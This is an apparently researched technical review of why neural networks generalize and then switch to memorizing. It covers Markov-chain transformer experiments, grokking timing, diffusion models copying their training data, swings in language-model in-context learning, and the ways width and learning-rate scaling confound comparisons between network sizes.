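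2-Mem is the best strategy on the training chains. An ideal version of it comes close to its best performance after about 100 states, because that is enough to identify the chain. 2-Gen has to estimate every probability from the sequence and needs about 10,000 states to do equally well. With sequences of 256 states, a network that can store all the chains therefore always does better by memorizing them.

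Every network starts with 1-Gen. If K is below about 94, the network moves to 1-Mem and then gradually to 2-Mem, without learning 2-Gen. If K is higher, the network switches abruptly to 2-Gen, and 2-Mem takes over later unless K is too large.

In 2-Mem, the first attention layer attaches the previous state to each position, and the first feed-forward layer turns each pair of neighboring states into a vector. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence, and the second feed-forward layer combines this average with the current state to produce the prediction.

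Gibson and colleagues call the average a task vector because it identifies the chain. To test this, they took the task vector from a sequence produced by one chain and inserted it while the network was reading a sequence from another. The network then predicted according to the first chain's table. The first feed-forward layer is necessary because averaging the raw pairs would preserve only how often each state occurs, not which state followed which.

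### A race at about 94 chains

To find the lower threshold, the researchers measured how much of the second attention layer's weight follows the pattern of an induction head, which 2-Gen depends on. They counted a network as having learned 2-Gen if this measure rose above 0.45 at any point in 10,000 steps. They then located the threshold by binary search, repeatedly training a network with K in the middle of the remaining range and discarding the half that the result ruled out.

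The change at the threshold is sharp. Of 64 networks trained with K fixed at 94 and different starting weights, all but a few either learned 2-Gen early or did not learn it within 50,000 steps.

The researchers explain this by treating the network's prediction as a mixture of two strategies:

p = θ·p_a + (1 − θ)·p_b

Here p_a and p_b are the probabilities that strategies a and b assign to the actual next state, and θ is the weight on strategy a. Training raises θ whenever a predicts better than b. It also adjusts the parameters behind a in proportion to θ and those behind b in proportion to 1 − θ. When θ is 0.9, a's share of the learning signal is nine times as large as b's. A small early lead can therefore determine which strategy dominates, even if the other would eventually have a lower loss.

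Their two interventions, described earlier, support this explanation. To slow 2-Gen, they cut the learning signal for attention to the previous state to a tenth of its normal size. They gave these runs ten times as many steps, so the doubling of the threshold isn't just a result of too little training. They also checked that each intervention mainly affected the strategy it targeted.

A shortage of storage can't explain a threshold of 94 chains. Networks trained on somewhat more chains than that learn 2-Gen first and then memorize the chains without gaining any weights, so they had enough capacity from the start.

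### A storage limit near 7,000 chains

The upper threshold, above which the network should never switch to memorizing, is harder to measure. The training loss keeps falling slowly, so no finite run can show that a network will never memorize. The estimate of 7,000 comes from how the delay before memorization grows with K.

Gibson and colleagues checked this estimate by counting how many chains a network had memorized. They counted a chain as memorized if the network's loss on sequences from that chain was more than 0.001 lower than 2-Gen's. Networks trained on a fresh chain for every sequence, which had nothing to memorize, typically differed from 2-Gen by about that much. They then fitted a curve to the fraction of chains memorized over time to estimate its final value.

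This final fraction falls steadily once K exceeds about 256. A straight line through the results reaches zero at about 5,000 chains, reasonably close to 7,000. Both figures are extrapolations, so the exact threshold is uncertain. The count also shows that the limit is gradual, since the network memorizes only some of the chains even when there are well below 5,000.

A rough count of weights suggests why. Each chain has 90 independent probabilities, nine for each of the ten current states, because the ten probabilities for each state must add up to one. The second feed-forward layer has 32,768 weights, about as many as the independent probabilities in 364 chains. At K = 7,000 there are 630,000 independent probabilities, about seven times the number of weights in the whole network. A network can store approximate tables, so the count doesn't predict a particular threshold, but storage could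 plausibly become a problem at a few hundred chains.

To find out which part causes the limit, the researchers built a simplified network with only the parts 2-Mem needs. One feed-forward part receives each pair of neighboring states directly, and the network averages its outputs into a task vector. A second feed-forward part makes the prediction from the task vector and the current state. The researchers gave each feed-forward part one or two hidden layers and kept the widths fixed.

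They found each design's threshold by binary search. A design passed at a given K if its training loss, averaged over 1,000 steps, fell below 2-Gen's within 400,000 steps.

| Part that gained a second hidden layer | Effect on the threshold |
|---|---|
| The part that encodes pairs of states | Almost none |
| The part that makes the prediction | Rose from about 100 to between 1,000 and 10,000 chains |

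Identifying the chain therefore seems easy, while retrieving its transition probabilities takes most of the capacity. Lengthening the task vector raised the threshold most sharply once the vector exceeded about 60 numbers.

This experiment has some weaknesses as evidence about feed-forward width. The researchers changed depth, and an extra hidden layer adds weights and also lets a network compute functions that are hard for a single layer. With the cutoff at 400,000 steps, a design that memorizes very slowly counts as unable to memorize, so the measured threshold partly reflects speed. The feed-forward layers in the full transformer have one hidden layer each, and the simplified network with that design had a threshold of only about 100, not 7,000. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which part matters than about the size of the limit.

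Extra capacity can go toward generalization instead of memorization. When the task vector had at least about 100 numbers, enough to hold a complete 10 × 10 table, and the training data contained a very large number of chains, the simplified network learned to generalize without an induction head. With few chains, it memorized them despite having the same capacity. The researchers saw something similar in the full transformer when they forced its second attention layer to average evenly over the sequence, with all four strategies reappearing once the embedding width passed about 100.

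### How speed and storage can both set limits

At the lower threshold, 94 chains, the network takes equally long to learn 2-Gen and to memorize. Memorizing takes longer with more chains, but the time to learn 2-Gen doesn't depend on K, so the network learns 2-Gen first above this point. At the upper threshold, 2-Gen and the best memorizing solution that fits in the network have equal losses.

| Number of chains | Strategy that forms first | Strategy with the lower final loss | Result |
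|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Memorizing | Memorizing | The network memorizes without learning 2-Gen |
| About 94 to 7,000 | 2-Gen | Memorizing | The network learns 2-Gen, then loses it |
| Above about 7,000 | 2-Gen | 2-Gen | The network keeps 2-Gen |

In Nguyen and Reddy's terms, the same network is rate-limited at 94 chains and capacity-limited near 7,000. Transient generalization occurs only between the two thresholds.

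Wider feed-forward layers could raise either threshold. If they memorize faster, the lower threshold should rise, and some networks that would have generalized for a while will memorize straight away. If they store more, the upper threshold should rise, and some networks that would have kept 2-Gen will lose it. The delay before memorization should shrink in either case, so the result of Wurgaft and colleagues is compatible with both explanations.

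Much longer runs could help separate speed from storage as explanations. If narrow networks eventually reach the same loss on the training tasks as wide ones, only later, speed is the better explanation, but if they level off at a higher loss, storage is. All the width comparisons end at 100,000 steps, so it is hard to tell which is happening.

### Earlier evidence on model size

Two studies from 2024 had already linked larger networks to memorization. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* used almost the same Markov-chain task and a two-layer transformer. When the researchers raised the embedding width from 64 to 256, the number of chains needed for 2-Gen to appear rose from 64 to 1,024.

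The paper argues that a wider network should have no trouble implementing 2-Gen, so the memorizing strategies must have formed relatively faster and kept it from taking over. The later finding that speed determines the lower threshold supports this explanation. But the paper also points out that a larger network has more weights for memorizing the chains, which is closer to a storage explanation. Quadrupling the embedding width normally multiplies the number of weights by about 16, so in this comparison the threshold grew in proportion to the number of weights.

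The researchers gave networks of every size the same estimated amount of computation, so a network with 16 times the weights trained for about a sixteenth as many steps. The shorter training probably doesn't explain the result. The default network learned 2-Gen after about 600 of its roughly 108,000 steps, so even a sixteenth of its run would be more than ten times as long as it needed.

The same paper contains evidence that the feed-forward layers hold the memorized chains. Its researchers could reconstruct the training chains' transition probabilities from the feed-forward units while a network was using a memorizing strategy, but not while it was using 2-Gen. When they trained networks on chains with two states instead of ten, 2-Gen almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains. A two-state chain has only two independent probabilities, so 2,048 of them have 4,096 in total, fewer than the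 5,760 in 64 ten-state chains. The total amount to memorize seems to matter, not just the number of tasks.

The Markov-chain experiment measured how much task diversity a network needs before it learns the general solution at all. Its result need not conflict with the 2023 finding that wider embeddings made in-context learning last longer on the image-label task, because that finding concerns how long a network keeps the general solution. The feed-forward layers normally grow with the embedding in both cases, so neither result isolates the effect of the residual stream.

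In a 2024 workshop paper, *The Effect of Model Capacity on the Emergence of In-Context Learning*, Ottlik, Ri and colleagues restricted the network's capacity instead of widening it. With enough capacity, their transformers learned the best possible estimator for the training tasks. When the restriction was tight enough, they shifted to an estimator suited to new tasks. The researchers attribute the shift to limited memorization, meaning that the smaller networks could not fully memorize the training tasks. However, smaller networks often memorize more slowly too, so the shift could also occur because memorization develops more slowly than the general solution. Longer training could distinguish the two explanations, because only a network that is merely slow would eventually return to the estimator for the training tasks.

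## Does the same pattern appear in grokking, diffusion models and language models?

Researchers studying grokking and diffusion models have measured memorization times at many network sizes. They also face the question of whether larger networks memorize sooner because they learn faster or because they have more capacity.

### Grokking runs in the opposite order

In grokking, the general solution appears after memorization and stays, so it isn't a transient capability. Grokking experiments are still relevant because they measure how fast networks of different sizes memorize, which the 2023 width experiment on the image-label task didn't measure.

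In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained two-layer transformers with one attention head to divide numbers modulo a prime p. Modulo 7, for example, 3/5 is 2, because 2 × 5 = 10, which wraps around to 3. They trained each network on half of all possible pairs and used the other half to test whether it had learned the rule. They varied the embedding width from 10 to 1,000 and scaled the feed-forward layers and the attention head in proportion, so the results don't show which of these parts mattered.

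To measure capacity, the researchers gave small networks random labels, which leave no rule to learn. Each example earns a score of

log₂ V + log₂ q

where V is the number of possible labels and q is the probability that the network gives to the right one. Guessing scores 0. Complete certainty scores log₂ V, or about 6.8 bits for p = 113, where V is 115. For each network they added up the scores and took the largest total over eight dataset sizes. The totals rose almost exactly in a straight line with the number of weights, at about 0.785 bits per weight. That rate is within the range that Nguyen and colleagues found with binary sequences, but it comes from networks with embedding widths of only 10 to 22, and Song and Ye applied it to much wider ones.

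The capacity fraction f is the share of a network's capacity that a dataset would fill. With n examples and P weights, it is

f = n·log₂ V / (0.785·P)

Song and Ye then timed how long networks of 44 different widths took to fit random labels, using datasets of ten different sizes. When they plotted the times against f, the points from all ten datasets fell roughly on one curve:

T = 12.068·exp(11.109 f)

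T is the number of epochs (passes through the training data), and the curve covers values of f from about 0.02 to 0.51. The table applies the curve to p = 113, where the 6,328 training pairs amount to about 43,300 bits.

| Capacity fraction f | Weights | Embedding width | Epochs to memorize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 138,000 | 62 | 1,030 |
| 0.2 | 276,000 | 89 | 110 |
| 0.1 | 552,000 | 128 | 37 |
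| 0.05 | 1,104,000 | 182 | 21 |

Doubling a network's capacity so that f drops from 0.4 to 0.2 cuts memorization time by a factor of about nine. The next doubling cuts it by a factor of three, and the one after that by less than half. Extra capacity therefore speeds up memorization a lot when the data nearly fill the network, but very little when there is plenty of room.

The exact steepness is uncertain. About a quarter of the runs didn't finish memorizing within 5,000 epochs, and the researchers left them out, so the curve probably understates the slowest times. A second fit, over a range that starts at f = 0.22, is steeper and predicts a 48-fold speedup when f falls from 0.5 to 0.25, compared with 16-fold for the curve above. Song and Ye also measured training accuracy with dropout on, a technique that randomly disables parts of the network during training. With dropout off, the measured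 times were 2 to 14 times shorter, and they fell most for the narrowest networks. Part of the apparent effect of size may therefore be that dropout hurts narrow networks more.

### Why small networks don't grok

Generalization also got faster with size, but less steeply. In Song and Ye's fit, the time to learn division is roughly inversely proportional to the number of weights. Small networks generalize faster than they memorize, so they learn the rule without any delay. As networks grow, memorization becomes the faster process, and grokking appears.

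The network size at which the two measured times crossed was a good predictor of the size at which grokking began. Across ten primes the rank correlation was 0.988, although grokking began in networks about 32% smaller than predicted. Storage capacity alone doesn't explain the size at which grokking began, because networks with more than enough capacity to memorize the training pairs still generalized straight away. Gibson and colleagues' lower threshold for Markov chains fits the same explanation.

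The fits also predicted that no network size would grok consistently for primes above about 168, because generalization would always be faster than memorization. Five networks still grokked consistently at primes between 173 and 191, but none of the sizes tested at 193, 197 or 199 did. Grokking returned at p = 197 when the researchers trained the networks on a smaller share of the pairs, which makes memorizing easier.

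Song and Ye use a weaker definition of grokking than usual. They count a network size as grokking if all ten runs showed some delay, and at many sizes the shortest delay was only a few epochs. They also tested networks with two to ten layers, but could locate both the crossing point and the start of grokking in only 2 of 25 cases, so the study provides no reliable evidence about depth.

The image-label task may fall on the flat end of the memorization curve. The labels that the 2023 default network had to store would fill only about 4% of its capacity (f ≈ 0.04). Doubling the embedding width would quadruple the weights, but the curve predicts that memorization would take only about a quarter less time. No one has tested whether the curve carries over to this task. If it does, the wider networks of 2023 memorized only slightly faster, and it would be less surprising under the kinetic account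 that they kept in-context learning (ICL) longer.

### An earlier map of network sizes

Before these timing experiments, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, had explained the effect of size through storage and weight norm. They trained one-layer transformers with four heads on addition modulo 113 and varied the hidden size, which is the embedding width, from 4 to 100. They argued that a larger network can memorize more pairs, and also needs fewer training pairs before the general solution becomes the cheaper one in terms of weight norm. Together, these two trends produce four regimes:

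| Hidden size | Training pairs | Regime | What the network does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3,000 | Progression | Memorizes some pairs, then partly generalizes because it can't store the rest |
| 32 | 2,600 | Ungrokking | Memorizes every pair and never generalizes |
| 32 | 3,000 | Semi-grokking | Memorizes every pair, then partly generalizes |
| 64 | 3,000 | Grokking | Memorizes every pair, then generalizes almost perfectly |

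The effect of size on generalization changes direction as networks grow. With 2,600 training pairs, accuracy on new pairs first rose with hidden size, then dropped to zero between sizes 24 and 40, and rose again. An experiment that compared only two sizes could therefore find that the larger network generalizes better or worse, depending on the sizes chosen. Most of the experiments on transient ICL compared only a few sizes.

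The limited-memorization account explains the left side of this curve, but not why even larger networks generalize again. Huang and colleagues attribute that to weight decay, as the norm-based account does. Their map describes where networks end up after long training and doesn't predict how fast they get there.

### Diffusion models generalize first and copy later

A diffusion model generates an image or a string by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. During training, the network is given real examples with noise added and learns to predict the noise. On a finite training set, the network with the lowest possible loss steers every noisy input back to one of the training examples. A diffusion model that has fully memorized its data produces only copies. Marion and Wu (2026) point out in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*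 that this differs from ordinary prediction, where a network can memorize its training data and still do well on new data.

Diffusion models are the closest parallel to transient ICL, because the network gains the ability to produce new, realistic samples and later loses it while its training loss keeps falling. On the image-label task, the solution that replaces the lost ability does no obvious harm, but in a diffusion model it defeats the model's purpose.

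In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on strings of 16 symbols built by nested rules. Each symbol at one level expands into one of four allowed pairs at the next. The rules allow about 6.4 billion strings, and the training set contained 20,000. Generating a valid string outside the training set is therefore good evidence that a model has learned the rules.

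Their network was a U-Net, which compresses its input in stages and then expands it again. It has no transformer layers, and no residual stream in the sense used so far. The researchers varied its width, meaning the number of channels in every convolutional layer, and kept the number of stages fixed. They tested widths of 256, 1,024 and 4,096, and the two larger networks had 25 million and 409 million weights.

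At every width, the network first learned to produce valid new strings and later began to copy. Within 4,000 epochs, more than 95% of the widest network's strings were copies, while the narrowest network barely reached 10% after 100,000. The widest network also took slightly longer to start producing valid strings, which further shortened its period of generalization.

The narrowest network seems to have had enough capacity to memorize the 20,000 strings, which take up at most 650,000 bits. If the number of weights scales with the square of the width, this network has about 1.6 million, which could store about 1.2 million bits at Song and Ye's rate. That rate may not carry over to U-Nets, which reuse the same weights at every position. If it does, f is about 0.5, where memorization is possible but very slow.

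Whole copies also understate how much the narrowest network had stored. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues counted how often parts of the generated strings matched parts of the training strings, and corrected for matches that a fair sampler would produce:

λ = (observed share − fair share) / (1 − fair share)

If the training set contains 20% of all valid half-strings, and 60% of the generated half-strings appear in it, λ is 0.5. By this measure, the narrowest network memorized parts of strings, though it rarely reproduced a whole one.

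### More room did less damage but didn't prevent copying

When copying began, the share of valid strings dipped and then recovered, and the dip was smaller in wider networks. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues hypothesize that training reassigns units from supporting the general rules to storing examples, and that a wide network has spare units to use instead. They didn't trace individual units to test this.

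If this is right, the result is hard to explain with the shared-space account. The widest network showed the least interference between the two solutions, yet it was the first to lose its ability to produce new strings. Extra width softened the transition but did not keep the general solution in use.

The researchers trained all widths with the same learning rate, so the wide networks may have changed more per step. They also compared two U-Nets, with 63 million and 109 million weights, on photographs of faces. The larger one began copying earlier and copied faster, but it also had an extra stage, so the two networks differed in both depth and width.

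### Is it capacity or training time?

*Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) reports that wider diffusion U-Nets trained on small photographs need larger training sets before they stop copying training images, and attributes this to their greater memorization capacity. The same result could occur if wider networks copy sooner, because at any fixed training length they would have copied larger datasets than narrow ones.

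Experiments with a single training length can't separate the effects of limited capacity from those of limited training time. *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features* (2026) describes U-Nets of widths 16 to 128, all trained for 200,000 steps to recover faces from noisy versions. With the weakest noise, the narrowest network memorized in 52% of cases when it had 32,768 training images, and in 99% when it had 8,192. It may have memorized more often with the smaller dataset because it had enough capacity to store that dataset, or because it had enough time to learn it.

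Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, followed U-Nets through training to tell these apart. They used gray images of faces, between 128 and 32,768 of them, and base widths W of 16, 32 and 64. The time until the network produced good images was proportional to 1/W and didn't depend on the number of images n. The time until it began to copy was proportional to n/W. Applying their rules to 4,096 training images gives these approximate times:

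| Base width | Weights | Steps to good images | Steps until copying begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 million | 190,000 | 2.5 million |
| 32 | 4 million | 94,000 | 1.2 million |
| 64 | 16 million | 47,000 | 610,000 |

The ratio between the two times is about 13 in every row. On this evidence, width speeds up the whole sequence without changing its order. A researcher who stopped all three networks after a million steps would find copying only in the widest, and might wrongly conclude that only the widest had the capacity for it.

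Bonnaire and colleagues attribute the delay to the shape of the function the network has to learn. To copy training images, the function must change sharply between neighboring ones, and networks tend to learn smooth functions first. More images make the copying function more irregular, so it takes longer to learn. The delay still grew with the number of images when the researchers used every image in every training step, so longer gaps between repeats of the same image don't explain it.

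They also expect that a network will never memorize if the number of training images exceeds some threshold, which depends on the network, because it can't represent the copying function. They propose that learning speed limits memorization on smaller datasets and capacity limits it on larger ones, as Gibson and colleagues did for Markov chains.

Their evidence on width has a weakness, though. To compare the curves, they divided each network's share of copies by its own final share. This aligns the timing, but it also removes the effect a storage limit would have, which is to make narrow networks level off at a lower share. The widths also span only a factor of four. Wide networks produced good output sooner, whereas in the strings experiment the widest network was slightly later. That experiment used a different optimizer, the procedure that turns the loss into weight changes, which may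 explain the difference.

Song and Ye's curve may reconcile the two explanations. In their random-label experiments, doubling the dataset should multiply the number of training steps by about 2.5 when f rises from 0.02 to 0.04, and by about 18 when f rises from 0.2 to 0.4. Bonnaire and colleagues found that doubling the number of images doubled the steps, as one would expect of networks far from their storage limit.

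Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, independently found that diffusion models with far more weights than they need generalize before they memorize. The researchers recommend stopping training at a point that scales with dataset size.

Marion and Wu consider it mostly settled that large diffusion models rarely copy their training data because copying would take longer than anyone trains them. They trained U-Nets on up to 16,384 small photographs, varying the number of channels to give networks of 3 million to 201 million weights. Larger networks began copying sooner, but they also produced better images before then. More training data also improved the images, but it delayed copying. If only the ratio of capacity to data mattered, enlarging the network should have had the same effect as reducing the data, and the images should have been worse.

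### What is known about language models

Nobody seems to have measured whether ICL fades sooner or later in larger language models. The available studies compare how often models of different sizes have an ability, or which sizes acquire it, but none plots crossover time against size.

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested checkpoints of OLMo3 models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, and another model family at 8 billion and 70 billion. One of their tests resembles the flipped-label test on the image-label task. The prompt contains reviews with the wrong labels, such as "negative" for a glowing one, and the model has to label a new review following the same flipped labeling. On movie reviews, small models consistently kept to the usual meaning of the labels, while large ones often followed the prompt.

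The abilities came and went repeatedly. In another test, the answers to the example sums run 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the model has to solve the next sum instead of continuing the count. The 32-billion-weight model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. The 7-billion-weight model scored close to zero throughout training on a similar letter-counting test. Ordinary benchmarks stayed stable over the same period, so the swings weren't general noise.

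Wen and colleagues attribute the swings to limited capacity. They suggest that general circuits compete with simpler ones learned early in training, and that the data in each stretch of training determine which circuits win. They could steer one checkpoint toward either copying patterns or solving the task by changing what it trained on next, which supports the claim about data. The evidence for limited capacity is mainly the comparison between model sizes, which doesn't isolate the effect of width, depth or any other single factor.

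Their tests also separate general from shallow solutions differently. On the image-label task, the general solution is an induction head that copies a label from the context. Wen and colleagues suggest that induction heads may be responsible when a model merely repeats an answer from the prompt, while other heads infer what the task is. A language model could therefore get better at one kind of ICL while getting worse at the other.

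Competition between tasks offers another reason why size might matter. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, analyzed 32 linear regression tasks that share an encoder with N dimensions, which play a role like that of the embedding width. Task k appears with frequency π_k, and its j-th feature has importance λ_kj. The best encoder keeps the N features with the highest utility:

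u = π_k·λ_kj

Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, and each has features of importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25 and so on. The common task's features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038, and the rare task's best feature has 0.05. With four dimensions, the encoder keeps only features of the common task, and it learns nothing about the rare task until it has a fifth dimension.

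In a further experiment, networks went without a rare task for long stretches, such as 1,280 steps, and then trained on a concentrated batch of it. Narrow networks learned some of the task from each batch, then lost it while training on common tasks. Wide networks kept more of it and built on it with the next batch. This is the clearest case here of extra width making an ability last, and the mechanism is close to the one in the shared-space account. But the network forgets the rare task while learning other tasks, without any replacement solution taking over, so the result may not carry over to ICL, where stored pairs answer the same questions.

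The researchers also trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion weights on ordinary text mixed with new tasks. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks, and the updates for different tasks interfered less in those models. Similarly, in 2024, Huang, Hu and colleagues found that when networks had to memorize random labels for subtraction while learning modular addition, a network had to be about 1,570 times larger before it generalized on addition. They increased both hidden size and depth, so the figure doesn't show which one helped.

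Small transformers trained on a different in-context task showed the opposite pattern. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), networks of four sizes learned to continue several interleaved time series. The larger ones improved earlier. Late in training, the error on new series rose while the error on the training series kept falling, most clearly in the larger networks.

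## What else changes when a network is made wider or deeper?

Most researchers who compared network sizes kept the learning rate the same. But at the same learning rate, a wide network changes faster than a narrow one. Width also alters the starting weights, the effect of a weight penalty and the size of each attention head. Any of these could move the crossover time even if the two solutions never competed for capacity.

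### One learning rate, different speeds

The image-label experiments used Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so every weight moves by about the learning rate at each step, whatever the size of its gradient. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If a unit has n inputs of typical size 1 and Adam moves every weight in the direction that reduces the loss, the sum changes by about n times the learning rate. At the highest rate used in 2023, 0.0003, that is about 0.02 per step for 64 inputs and 0.08 for 256, so the wider layer's output changes four times as fast.

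This is an upper estimate, because the changes don't all line up with later inputs. Still, *Tensor Programs V* (2022) reports the same pattern in real transformers. Over the first four Adam steps, the attention scores and final output scores changed more in wider networks, while the word embeddings changed by the same amount at every width, because the network looks up each embedding as a row and doesn't sum over the width.

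With plain gradient descent, one step also changes the output more in a wider network. Consider a network with one input number x, n hidden units and one output, f(x) = (V·U)x. The entries of U usually start with magnitudes around 1, and those of V around 1/√n. One step with a learning rate of 1 adds θU to V, where θ depends on the error. This changes the output by θ(U·U)x. Since U·U is about n, the change is about 64θx with 64 hidden units and 256θx with 256.

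Dividing the overall learning rate by four would return the layers to their old learning speed, but the embeddings would then learn a quarter as fast as before. The maximal update parametrization avoids this by giving each kind of weight its own scaling rule. The table shows these rules under Adam when all widths grow fourfold, for example from an embedding width of 64 to 256.

| Weights | Learning rate | Variance of the starting weights |
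|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings and biases | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Matrices inside the layers | Divided by 4 | Divided by 4, as usual |
| Output weights | Divided by 4 | Divided by 16 instead of the usual 4 |

Attention scores also need a different scale. Transformers normally divide them by the square root of the head width, but the corrected version divides them by the head width itself. The square root is appropriate when the query and key vectors are unrelated, but training makes them related.

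As the width of a simple image classifier grew from 256 to 8,192, its best learning rate shifted by a factor of about ten with standard scaling but stayed the same with the correction. Under standard scaling, width could look helpful or harmful depending on the learning rate. At a low rate, wider transformers reached a lower loss until the width reached 2,048, and at a high rate they could do worse than narrow ones throughout.

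In 2023, Singh and colleagues used the same schedule for every embedding width. If their wide networks had simply learned faster, in-context learning (ICL) should have faded sooner, but it faded more gently. Faster learning alone would therefore have worked against their finding. Subtler effects are still possible, since the layers sped up and the embeddings did not.

The confound fits the feed-forward result of Wurgaft and colleagues much better. When only the feed-forward layer gets wider, the matrix W_V, which writes back to the residual stream, gains inputs while W_K keeps the same number. Under Adam, a 16-fold increase in hidden units could let W_V change the layer's output up to 16 times as fast, which would be expected to cause an earlier switch to memorization. The diffusion models of Bonnaire and colleagues took time proportional to 1/W, where W is the width, both to produce good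 images and to begin copying training images. A fixed learning rate could produce that scaling even if capacity had no effect.

### Do training curves match after the correction?

A corrected learning rate doesn't make a narrow network behave like a wide one. *Tensor Programs V* compared four-layer language models with widths from 256 to 32,768, using the same settings and one run per width. The wider models matched or beat the narrower ones throughout almost all of training. As width increases, the best learning rate stabilizes at a much smaller width than the function the network learns, and the paper leaves the reason as an open question.

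How closely the curves match depends on the task and on how long training lasts. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, trained networks with this parametrization on data that they did not repeat, or repeated only a few times:

| Task | Width needed for nearly matching curves | Length of training |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying 5 million small images | 128 | One pass through the data |
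| ImageNet, a large collection of photographs | About 512 | Four passes |
| Predicting Wikipedia text | About 4,000 | One pass |

Narrow networks agreed with wide ones early in training and then fell behind. The wider the network, the longer the agreement lasted. Random starting weights explain only part of the gap. When the researchers averaged the outputs of many narrow networks, which cancels out most of the randomness, the average still did worse than a single wide network.

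The gaps between widths were larger when the networks saw the same data many times. On 200,000 repeated images, the training loss kept changing with width even in the widest networks. The image-label task lies in between, because its sequences almost never repeat but each of its characters appears thousands of times. Fading also happens late in training, and the narrowest 2023 network had a width of only 64, so corrected curves would probably still differ between widths. That is useful for testing capacity, because the remaining differences can't come from a mismatched learning rate.

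The correction isn't perfect in short runs either. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) applies it to networks that combine attention with state-space layers, which carry a running summary along the sequence. After 2,000 steps at one shared learning rate, a 16-layer network had a loss of 4.219 at width 256, 4.262 at width 512 and 4.164 at width 1,024. Comparing only the first two widths would have shown the wider network doing worse.

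### Scaling the layers of a deep network

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream. If every layer changes its output by the same amount per step, 18 layers can move the stream 1.5 times as far as 12. Depth extensions of the parametrization therefore shrink each layer's contribution:

new stream = old stream + m^(−α) × layer output

One way to adjust for added depth is to multiply each layer's contribution by m^(−α), where m is the depth divided by the depth of a reference network and α lies between 0.5 and 1. Going from 12 to 18 layers multiplies each contribution by 0.67 if α = 1 and by 0.82 if α = 0.5. With α = 0.5, the learning rates inside the layers also have to fall.

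Researchers disagree about which value of α to use. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, trained language models with 2 to 128 layers and found that only α = 1 kept the best learning rate stable. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*, found that both α = 0.5 and α = 1 worked, and that α = 0.5 did slightly better in the largest model. They noted that Dey and colleagues' public code didn't follow their paper's recommendations for one of Adam's settings, which might explain the difference.

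Adjusting training for depth changed one conclusion about network shape. An influential 2020 study of language models found that a width about 100 times the depth was the most efficient, and many later models followed it. Dey and colleagues argue that such comparisons put deep models at a disadvantage because their training wasn't adjusted for depth. With the adjustment, models only ten times as wide as they were deep were still close to the most efficient.

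The same flaw could explain the 18-layer network's lower peak in the 2023 depth experiment, because its layers together may have changed the residual stream too much at each step. A run that corrects for this could show whether the peak recovers.

### Networks that barely leave their starting point

In feature learning, a network fits its training data by substantially changing its internal representations. In lazy learning, it combines the random features it started with and moves each weight only slightly. A very wide lazy network behaves like a kernel machine. Which kind of learning occurs depends on how the starting weights and learning rates scale with width. Vyas and colleagues cite earlier work showing that multiplying a network's output by a large constant makes the network lazier, because tiny weight changes are then enough to fit the data.

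With the standard starting weights, dividing the overall learning rate by the width keeps a wide network stable, but *Tensor Programs V* notes that the network then approaches the kernel limit. An experiment that used this fix would therefore compare a narrow network that learns features with a wide one that hardly does.

ICL on the image-label task needs large changes in attention, so a lazy network would struggle to build the two-layer circuit. But in-context regression might still rise and fall in a lazy network, because Turnbull and Simon found the same rise and fall in kernel machines. Two networks with similar accuracy curves could therefore have learned in different ways. One could check this by measuring how far the attention patterns move from their starting point at each width. When Vyas and colleagues used the corrected parametrization, the attention patterns they measured became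 nearly identical as width increased.

Attention scores at initialization also depend on network size. With corrected scaling, they vary randomly with a standard deviation of about one over the square root of the head width, or 0.35 for heads of width 8 and 0.18 for heads of width 32. This difference matters because, in Nguyen and Reddy's model, the time to acquire ICL depends exponentially on the initial sharpness of attention. Initializing the query and output weights to zero removes the difference, and *Tensor Programs V* found that this did not reduce performance.

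### The same penalty presses differently

Weights in a square matrix of width n are usually initialized with variance 1/n, so their squares sum to about n. For a whole transformer layer with feed-forward layers four times the embedding width, the sum is about 9n. Twelve such layers therefore start with a total of about 6,900 at width 64 and 27,600 at width 256.

Singh and colleagues tested weight penalties in 2023 by adding the squared weights, multiplied by a coefficient, to the loss. A coefficient of 0.0001, the strongest that still helped ICL, would add about 0.7 to the narrow network's initial loss and 2.8 to the wide network's. For comparison, guessing among 1,600 labels gives a loss of about 7.4. Much of the wide network's penalty would come from random starting weights that no solution needs, so the weights that store labels would account for a smaller share of it.

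Adam complicates this because it rescales the penalty's gradient together with the gradient from the data. A weight that the data hardly affect can shrink at nearly the full learning rate, while a weight with large data gradients hardly shrinks. The penalty's strength therefore depends on the size of the data gradients, which can change with width. This problem doesn't affect the 2023 width comparison, which used no penalty.

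AdamW, a common variant of Adam, shrinks the weights in a separate step. In the widely used PyTorch version, each weight shrinks by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay coefficient. If a researcher corrects for width by dividing the learning rate by four, the weights shrink a quarter as fast unless the researcher also multiplies the coefficient by four. Both Dey and colleagues and Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore multiply the coefficient for these weights by the factor by which the width increases.

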